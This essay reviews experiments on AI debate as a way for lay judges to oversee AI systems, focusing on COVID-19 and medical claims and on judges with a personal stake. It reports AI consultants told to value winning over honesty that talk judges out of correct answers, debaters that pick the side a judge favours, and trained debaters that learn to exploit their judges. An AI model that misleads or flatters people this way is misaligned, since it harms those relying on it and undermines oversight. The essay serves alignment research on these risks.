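Early results favored debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked human judges questions about a text that only the AI systems could read. The judges answered 88 percent correctly with a debate and 60 percent without help. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But few people have the kind of strong opinions about a text they have never seen that many have about vaccines.

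### Mainstream and skeptical judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had firm views about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

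The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for claims that would sound plausible whether true or false, and on which people's existing beliefs might influence their answers. They checked the results by hand and kept 121. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalized COVID-19 patients, and another that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

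A judge first decided whether a claim was true or false and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers, and the judge could question either. After three rounds, she gave a new verdict and confidence rating and explained her decision. A consultancy also had three rounds, but with only one copy of GPT-4o. Both kinds of session took about 11 minutes.

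The judges could not read the sources, so they had to rely on what the AI systems told them. The researchers gave the systems both reliable sources and misinformation to cite. They also told the consultant that winning was "the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct before and after each kind of session.

| | Before | After | Sessions |
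|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 232 |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 227 |
| Skeptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 216 |
| Skeptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 221 |

Across all judges, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Guessing would give 50 percent. Judges still got about three claims in ten wrong after debate.

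After the sessions, mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and skeptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The skeptics' difference could easily be due to chance, and it also overstates the benefit of debate. Skeptics started out slightly more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies, so their accuracy improved by only 2 points more with debate.

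Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in each group. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because the consultants made them less accurate, but this difference between the groups is uncertain (p = 0.13).

The two groups were also about equally accurate at the start, so trusting vaccines and masks apparently did not help people much in judging the particular claims. Someone can be certain that the virus came from a laboratory and have no idea whether men have more antibodies than women. The experiment tested people with strong beliefs about the pandemic, but not necessarily about every claim they judged.

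### Did the judges resist or yield?

If people defend their opinions, a consultant who disagrees with them should have trouble changing their minds. The next table divides the consultancy sessions by whether the judge was right at first and which answer the consultant argued for.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant defended | Sessions | Judge changed her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The correct answer | 135 | 10% |
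| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |
| Wrong | The correct answer | 83 | 75% |
| Correct | The wrong answer | 140 | 51% |

Most judges did not resist when the consultant disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues wrote that disagreement often made judges resist. Judges changed their answers in 60 percent of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, compared with 14 percent of those in which it agreed. Many gave up a correct answer after talking with a consultant that was wrong.

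Consultants were more likely to win over a judge who disagreed with them when the consultant was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 75 to 51, or 1.5. A consultant changing a judge's mind is therefore only weak evidence that the consultant is right. Consultants who disagreed with the judge corrected 62 wrong answers but talked judges out of 71 correct ones, so the judges would have done slightly better to ignore them.

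It is harder to tell whether the judges yielded too easily. A woman who is unsure about a claim has good reason to change her mind when a well-informed advisor gives her detailed evidence against it. Deferring to an AI system also makes sense if she assumes it is usually right, though that assumption was wrong here. Judges who started out more confident yielded less, as they should under Bayes' rule. In the consultancies, those with confidence above 70 gave up 27 percent of their correct answers, while those at 40 or below gave up 41 percent.

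Skeptics were harder to mislead. Consultants defending the wrong answer talked them out of 39 percent of their correct answers, compared with 61 percent for mainstream judges. Simple stubbornness does not seem to explain this, because skeptics accepted corrections from consultants who were right nearly as often as mainstream judges did (72 compared with 78 percent). They were also more likely to change a wrong answer when the consultant supported it (28 compared with 9 percent). A general distrust of confident advice may have protected them. But each percentage comes from between 40 and 76 sessions, and these are the most striking of many possible comparisons.

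The averages could still hide some defensiveness. A skeptic might readily change her mind about antibodies but refuse to about vaccine safety, and the published figures do not separate claims that suited a judge's views from claims that did not. Researchers could have mainstream and skeptical judges hear the same arguments about the same claim, then compare how much each group changes its mind. Even this would not separate what the judges believed from what they wanted to be true. The experiment measured their beliefs about COVID-19, but not their wishes or what they personally had to lose.

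### What the second debater changes

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often judges gave up correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones.

| | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Skeptical judges, debate | 17% | 46% |
| Skeptical judges, consultancy | 25% | 49% |

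Debate helped judges keep correct answers, but it was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong ones, even though one of the two debaters always defended the correct answer and the consultant did so only about half the time. This is because an opponent makes true arguments less persuasive, as well as false ones. Judges who started out wrong changed their answers 75 percent of the time when a consultant argued for the correct answer, but only 45 percent of the time in debates.

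An honest consultant would have led judges to the correct answer more often than a debate did. Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant defended it, and in 37 percent when the consultant defended the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a consultant who was right more often, that consultant would need to be right about 70 percent of the time to match the accuracy of debate.

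Many AI systems probably answer questions like these correctly more than 70 percent of the time when nobody tells them which side to take. But debate is meant for cases in which people cannot tell whether a system is trying to mislead them. Average accuracy provides little reassurance in those cases, because a system could be right about masks and antibodies and still mislead people about one drug.

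Judges in the debates probably also had better material. According to classifications by two AI models, debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases and consultants in about half. Neither group relied much on stories or appeals to empathy.

### Confidence after the arguments

A judge who is wrong does less harm if she knows she might be wrong. Her confidence is well calibrated when it matches her accuracy, so that she is right about 80 percent of the time when she says she is 80 percent sure. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between her confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90 percent confident scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

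Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, where lower is better, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, the judges scored worse than they would have by saying 50 percent every time. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, about twice the increase among those who stayed wrong through a debate. Both formats left judges overconfident, especially when they gave ratings above 80.

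The scores treat judges' confidence ratings as probabilities, which some judges may not have intended. With only two possible answers, a judge who gives her own answer a 30 percent chance of being right should choose the other one, so judges who gave such ratings probably meant only that they were not very sure. Treating these ratings as probabilities makes the scores look worse than they should, but it affects both formats, so it is unlikely to explain why judges became better calibrated in one and worse in the other.

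### Fifty-one judges, chosen for good reasoning

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign judges to the two formats. They ran all the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges to the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Such people may be harder to mislead in any format. Judges had also completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each before the debates, which may have made some of them warier of GPT-4o.

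The selected judges did not seem to know much more about the claims, since their accuracy before the debates was only about 2 points higher than that of all the judges before the consultancies. But the main benefit of debate was that judges gave up fewer correct answers, which is also what one would expect from more careful or more experienced judges. Comparing the same 51 people in both formats would remove the effect of selection but not of practice, while random assignment would address both.

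Each format produced 448 verdicts, but these contain less information than verdicts from 448 different people, because each judge decided several debates and someone who is easily impressed by citations will be impressed each time. If, say, two verdicts from the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, then with 8.8 debates per judge the 448 verdicts would be worth only about 250 independent ones. The comparison of mainstream and skeptical judges accounts for this, but the chi-squared tests of how often judges changed their answers treat every session as independent. Debate's overall advantage of 10 points is large enough that it would probably survive such a correction, but the differences within small groups of sessions are much less secure.

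In the published version of the study, people also judged claims about climate change, and Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. Since the advantage for COVID-19 was 10 points, the advantage for climate was apparently about 4. Debate did better on both topics, but the smaller gap for climate suggests that the size of its benefit depends on the topic, the judges or both.

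### AI systems in place of the judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the COVID-19 claims. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and told it to judge as that person. After debates, these simulated judges were right 77.3 percent of the time, or 78.5 percent if the debaters also knew the judge's background. When GPT-4o was not given a person to simulate, it was right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as the human judges.

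The simulated judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, which is a reason to doubt that they imitated them well. After debates, they gave the same verdict as the human judge 66 percent of the time. But two judges who are right 70 and 78.5 percent of the time would agree on about 61 percent of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. The assumed identities added little after debates, since GPT-4o without one agreed with the human judges 68 percent of the time. In consultancies, the identities raised agreement from 52 to 65 percent.

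A model told that it distrusts vaccines still has what it learned about them, and its own health is not at risk. Simulated judges may be useful for checking claims, but they cannot show how a frightened or defensive person would respond to a debate.

AI judges seem to share the human judges' tendency to yield to a lone advisor. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested them on computer code, logic and mathematics, and found that a full consultancy led to much more false agreement than a debate. In one pairing of Claude Opus models, the judge agreed with the consultant every time. It would still have been right in 60.8 percent of cases, because the consultant was right that often. The researchers therefore used a measure that penalizes constant agreement. This measure depends on how many of the answers are correct, a problem they later acknowledged the paper had not dealt with. Debate still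 did better when they reanalyzed the data.

### Debaters that suit their arguments to the judge

A debater that knows what a judge believes can choose arguments to match. It might cite a government agency to a judge who trusts the government, and a doctor who quit such an agency to a judge who does not. In Rahman and colleagues' simulations, accuracy was only about one point higher when the debaters knew the judge's background. Both debaters had the same information, so any benefit may have canceled out. The researchers had also assigned each debater a side that it could not abandon.

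*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) examines which side models defend when they can choose. The researchers first measured which answer each model favored on subjective questions. They then described a judge with the opposite view and let the model pick a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over the one they had favored.

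If both debaters argued for what the judge already believed, a judge with defensive motives would have even less reason to reconsider, and she might feel reassured that two systems had examined the question. Assigning the debaters opposite sides prevents them from both openly supporting her view. But a debater could still argue feebly for a position that it expects the judge to dislike, and a lay judge would have trouble telling whether the position was weak or the debater had made little effort to defend it.

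The models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had initially favored. This would help judges if models usually favored the truth, but the questions were subjective, so the experiment cannot show whether they do. However, when raters compared pairs of arguments, they rated the ones that went against a model's own view higher in quality. So the arguments that people or models rate as best may not be the ones that change a judge's mind.

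The order of the arguments mattered too. When the debaters took turns, the second had a significant advantage, perhaps because it could answer the first. Rahman and colleagues found that the order also affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. One remedy is to have both debaters write their arguments before seeing each other's. Swapping the order in half of the debates would at least keep the advantage from always going to the same side.

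### When both debaters are wrong

The COVID-19 claims were either true or false, so one debater always defended the correct answer. Without this guarantee, debate can badly mislead judges. Elasky and Nakasako had AI models judge solutions to programming problems, including in a format where each debater defended its own solution. In one test, the judge accepted 90 percent of the incorrect solutions after a debate, about three times as many as after a consultancy or with no arguments. When neither participant had a correct solution, the judge was right 11 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent of the time after a consultancy.

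Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who sees two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. The judge remained more skeptical with a single consultant. The judges were AI models and the questions were about code, so human judges of medical claims may behave differently, though it is easy to imagine a person making the same mistake.

Medical disputes are often framed in a way that allows both debaters to be wrong. One system might argue that coffee prevents a disease and another that coffee causes it, when in fact it does neither. A judge who has to pick a winner will then be wrong whichever she chooses. It would be safer to hold two separate debates, one on whether coffee prevents the disease and one on whether coffee causes it, with one system arguing yes and the other no in each.

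## What should we expect when the question concerns the judge's own health?

Rahman and colleagues chose their judges for their beliefs about COVID-19, but a person can hold such beliefs without having a personal stake in the answer. A skeptic who wrongly thinks that hydroxychloroquine helps hospitalized patients may be healthy and never need the drug, so if she judges a debate about it, at worst she has to admit a mistake. A heavy coffee drinker who judges a debate about caffeine, however, may have to conclude that she has been harming herself and should give up something she enjoys every morning.

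Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also studied judges' beliefs. Their topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person judged only one session, so practice could not affect the results, unlike in the COVID-19 experiment. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent with debate and fell from 51 to 49 percent with consultancy. However, the debate group started 10 points lower, and by a rough calculation chance could explain the difference in final accuracy. Questions such as whether supersonic aircraft ever existed also had no bearing on the judges' own health.

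No published experiment on AI debate appears to have varied what the judge personally stood to lose. We therefore have to infer how judges with a personal stake would respond from older research on defensive processing, which did not involve AI debaters.

### The closest experiments

Experiments on AI health advice usually vary the message or its label. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot, a single AI message and expert material. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* varied whether readers thought a human, an AI system or both had written the advice. In the screening trial, 21 participants found material unconvincing or inadequate because they saw no need for it. Some may have been denying a risk, while others may have had a recent colonoscopy. Researchers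 cannot easily tell these people apart unless they randomly assign who has a personal stake.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, varied how much was at risk for fictional patients. Their 1,502 American participants read advice about diet and about chest discomfort, attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They rated accurate but counterintuitive advice less credible than intuitive advice, by 0.20 points on a 5-point scale for diet and 0.48 points for chest discomfort. The counterintuitive advice about chest discomfort was that the patient probably had acid reflux, which was good news. Participants were therefore especially wary of reassurance, the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce, but they were judging advice about someone else's symptoms.

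The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarizes five studies in which Gaczek and colleagues found a similar wariness. People were more reluctant to follow an AI system instead of a human when the diagnosis was good news, and anxiety about health made this reluctance stronger. But people can follow a recommendation without believing it, because an unnecessary trip to the hospital takes an afternoon and wrongly staying home could kill them. The same fear of a serious mistake might make a judge more willing to accept a warning about her own health, particularly if she could act on it easily.

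Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people resisted AI providers when choosing care for themselves but not when choosing it for others, apparently because they thought an AI system would overlook what was unique about them. The experiment was about choosing a provider, so it does not show how people judge unwelcome claims. But it suggests that a judge could excuse herself from accepting an AI debater's evidence by saying that it may be right about most people but the system doesn't know her.

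### Four predictions

We should expect a judge with a stake in the answer to ask more questions of the debater who argues for the unwelcome side, because people in Ditto and Lopez's experiments examined bad test results more closely than good ones. Researchers could count the judge's questions, but they would also need to read them to tell doubt from acceptance. A judge who asks "How large was the study?" may be looking for a flaw, but one who asks "Would switching to decaf help?" has probably begun to accept the claim.

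We should also expect a judge who drinks coffee to be more sensitive to weak points in the case against coffee than in the case for it. When Ditto and colleagues told people how reliable a medical test was, the information mattered far more to those with bad results. If the debater warning about coffee relies on a badly run study, a coffee drinker may be more likely than a tea drinker to reject it. If the debater defending coffee relies on an equally bad study, the coffee drinker may accept it. Her stake would then improve some verdicts and worsen others, depending on which debater had the weaker case.

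If a judge can do nothing about the danger, she may refuse to engage, as most people at risk of Huntington's disease did when they declined the test. Witte's model predicts similar avoidance in people who feel helpless. Such a judge might leave before the debate ended, and researchers who analyzed only finished debates would miss her. She might also click through the debate without asking anything. If researchers counted questions without noting whether a treatment existed, her silence could cancel out the extra questions of judges who thought they could protect themselves.

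Finally, a judge may accept the unwelcome claim without intending to act on it. The vaccine corrections in the 2014 trial and in the experiment by Porter and colleagues improved beliefs without strengthening intentions. This would not matter much to a developer who needs only the verdict to train an AI system, but it would matter more to a clinic that used debates to help patients decide about treatment.

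### Would an opposing debater help?

A coffee drinker who hears only a consultant's claim that coffee is harmful has to think of her own objections. In a debate, an articulate system supplies them, with citations. The capital punishment experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper suggests that this is a risk, because the two sides' views moved further apart only after they had also read criticisms and counterarguments.

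On the other hand, those participants read fixed texts, while an AI debater can reply. If the coffee drinker takes comfort in a study that found no harm, the other debater can point out that it followed people for only six weeks. If Kunda is right that people need a justification for believing what they want, a good rebuttal may leave the coffee drinker without one.

To correct a judge's reasoning, the debater has to know what the judge is thinking. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal debate between human experts in which the lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. That may be less effective with a defensive judge, who could ask about sample sizes when her real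 reason for doubt is that her grandmother drank coffee until she was ninety.

Irving and Askell thought that debate could amplify either good or bad judgment. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could end up with less biased debates. A judge who welcomes misleading evidence and rejects explanations of what is wrong with it would reward debaters for supplying more of it. They suggested that debate might work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, but they called this only an intuition. The threshold could also differ between questions, so one person might be above it when judging other people's illnesses and below it when judging her own.

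Training could make the problem worse. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues trained their debaters to win over these judges. A system rewarded for persuading frightened people might learn to reassure them whatever the evidence shows. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

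### A judge who gives bad news half weight

A simple model shows how defensiveness could change a verdict. Its numbers are invented, and its discount is not an estimate from any experiment.

Suppose that coffee causes a certain disease, and that a coffee drinker initially gives this a 30 percent chance. Her odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She then hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, her new odds should be 4 × 30/70, or about 1.71. This is a probability of 63 percent, so she should decide that the claim is true.

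Now suppose that she gives unwelcome evidence only part of its proper weight:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^weight

A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a weight of 0 means that she ignores the evidence. A weight of one-half halves the amount that the evidence adds to the logarithm of her odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. The ratio falls from 4 to 2, so her new odds are 0.86 and her probability is 46 percent. She has moved 16 points toward the truth but still gives the wrong verdict, as she would with any weight below about 0.61.

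The model can also represent the two ways an opponent might affect her. In the table, the warning is stronger, with a likelihood ratio of 8, and she discounts only the bad news.

| What the judge hears | Full weight | Half weight for bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The warning alone | 77% | 55% |
| The warning and reassuring evidence that halves the odds | 63% | 38% |
| The warning, the reassurance and a rebuttal that removes its force | 77% | 55% |

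The reassurance lowers both judges' estimates, but it reverses only the defensive judge's verdict. A successful rebuttal restores the correct verdict without making her any less defensive. The row that best describes a real debate depends on how good the rebuttal is and whether she gives it full weight. She may discount it, because a rebuttal that takes away her reassurance is also bad news.

The discount matters most when the evidence is moderate. If a second, independent study also had a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 16, and she would reach 63 percent even at half weight. The discount can also protect her from error. If coffee were harmless and the original evidence were misleading, she would correctly reject the claim that a judge who gave the evidence full weight would accept.

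Researchers cannot detect the discount from the verdict alone. Someone who started at 18 percent and gave the evidence full weight would also end up at about 46 percent, as would someone who started at 30 percent and honestly thought the evidence had a likelihood ratio of only 2. They would need to know what judges believed beforehand and how people without a stake weighed the same evidence.

### Why more judges may not correct the error

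A developer could try to correct one judge's mistake by asking several people and taking the majority's answer. By Condorcet's jury theorem, this improves accuracy if the judges make independent mistakes and each is right more than half the time. With 11 independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 25 percent of the time. Irving and Askell noted the risk that a majority vote can make errors more likely when they suggested studying teams of judges.

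When all the judges on a panel share a stake in the question, each can become more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. A judge who gives it full weight will accept the claim if she started above 20 percent, while one who gives it half weight must have started above 33 percent. If most people start between these figures, most tea drinkers, who give the evidence full weight, will accept the claim, and most coffee drinkers, who give it half weight, will reject it. If the claim is true, adding more coffee drinkers to the panel makes a wrong verdict more likely.

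In Carro and colleagues' experiment, majority votes after debate were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for individual judges. Votes weighted by confidence did slightly better, at 65 percent. Confident judges were more often right, but this might not hold for people with a stake in the answer. A coffee drinker who has found a persuasive reason to dismiss the evidence could be confident and wrong, and weighting would then give her vote more influence.

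Mixing judges helps if it makes their errors differ. In the model, averaging the estimates of one coffee drinker (46 percent) and one tea drinker (63 percent) on the log scale gives 55 percent, enough for the correct verdict. For a majority vote to reach that verdict, the tea drinkers would have to outnumber the coffee drinkers. The errors of people with opposite wishes could also cancel out. If the coffee drinker's husband wants her to cut down and gives the same evidence one and a half times its proper weight, he will reach 77 percent, and averaging his estimate with hers gives the correct 63 percent.

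Exact cancellation like this is unlikely, and for many diseases nobody hopes that the bad news is true. Mixing also cannot correct a false belief that everyone shares. The simplest remedy may be a panel made up only of people without a stake, if they are available. But they might miss flaws in a false warning that a worried person would find, and in a pandemic almost everyone has a stake.

A study of AI panels gives some indirect support for mixed panels. When Carro and colleagues had AI judges discuss their verdicts, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58 to 64 percent but did not help panels of copies of one model. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no clear difference to final accuracy. But the models had been told what to believe and had no health at stake, so the result concerns differences in models and assumed identities, not in stakes.

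### The case for studying the judges

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that AI developers needed social scientists, because training an AI system on people's judgments works only if those judgments are good. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having human experts argue both sides, with one of them lying, to test whether honesty was the winning strategy. Honest debaters might win an experiment only because their opponents were inexperienced at lying, so the debaters would need practice before the result meant much.

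AI systems can now play the debaters, but the questions about judges remain unanswered. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", much as Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified amateurs who were unusually good at forecasting. They also asked whether skill in one subject would carry over to another. For medical questions, researchers should also ask whether it carries over from other people's health to the judge's own, since someone who is excellent at judging debates about supersonic aircraft might be poor at judging one about a lump in her breast.

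One proposed remedy for questions that people judge badly is to stop relying on their judgment for those questions. A developer could exclude judges with a medical stake, but a patient deciding about her own treatment cannot hand the decision to someone with no stake in the outcome.

Some research followed. Later in 2019, for example, researchers at OpenAI studied how people could get correct answers from experts in fields they do not know, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. But *AI alignment is a human problem*, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues wrote with Irving, still calls the cognitive and social side of human judgments "strikingly under-examined" and lists biased judgment among five obstacles to supervising AI systems.

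### An experiment that would test the predictions

Researchers can randomly choose which claim a person judges, even though they cannot randomly make people heavy coffee drinkers. For example, they could record participants' blood types, then randomly assign half to judge a claim that their own type carries a higher risk of some disease and half to judge such a claim about another type. Nobody chooses a blood type because of beliefs about its safety, and the researchers would not have to invent a diagnosis.

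Medical experts would first determine which claims are true. The researchers would use claims that people without a stake consider about 50 percent likely, and tell everyone that half are true, so that the unwelcome answer is no more surprising than the welcome one. They would still ask each judge how likely she thinks the claim is, then randomly assign her to a debate or a consultancy.

Including both true and false warnings is essential. The following invented figures show the percentage of judges who accept an unwelcome claim.

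| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Stake, discounts all bad news | 55% | 25% | 65% |
| Stake, examines bad news more closely | 70% | 25% | 72.5% |

Judges who discount all bad news about their own health reject more true warnings than judges with no stake, but also more false ones, so their overall accuracy is the same. A study that reported only overall accuracy would therefore miss the effect of having a stake. These judges would look worse than the others in a study that used only true warnings, and better in one that used only false warnings.

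Comparing the formats would show whether an opponent mainly supplies excuses or removes them. If debate raises accuracy less among judges with a stake than among others, and those with a stake reject more true warnings, the opponent is probably mainly supplying excuses. If debate raises their accuracy more, the rebuttals are probably helping somewhat. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 2,800 judges, with one session each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in debate's benefit between the two groups. Carro and colleagues had 507 human judges across five conditions.

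The researchers would count the questions put to each side and ask judges to list faults in both cases. They could tell a random half of the judges that a simple treatment removes the added risk and tell the rest that no treatment exists, using diseases for which each statement is accurate. They would also record everyone who left early. To measure intention, they would ask the people with a stake whether they planned to take a protective step, and compare their answers with those of people of the same blood type who had judged an unrelated claim.

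Afterward, the researchers would have to correct the false warnings as thoroughly as they would a false diagnosis. They should also ask the judges how worried they had been. A slightly higher risk of a rare disease may not frighten anyone, just as the mild version of the disease in Kunda's experiments apparently did not. If the judges were not worried, a lack of defensiveness would be weak evidence of how they would judge a claim that frightened them.
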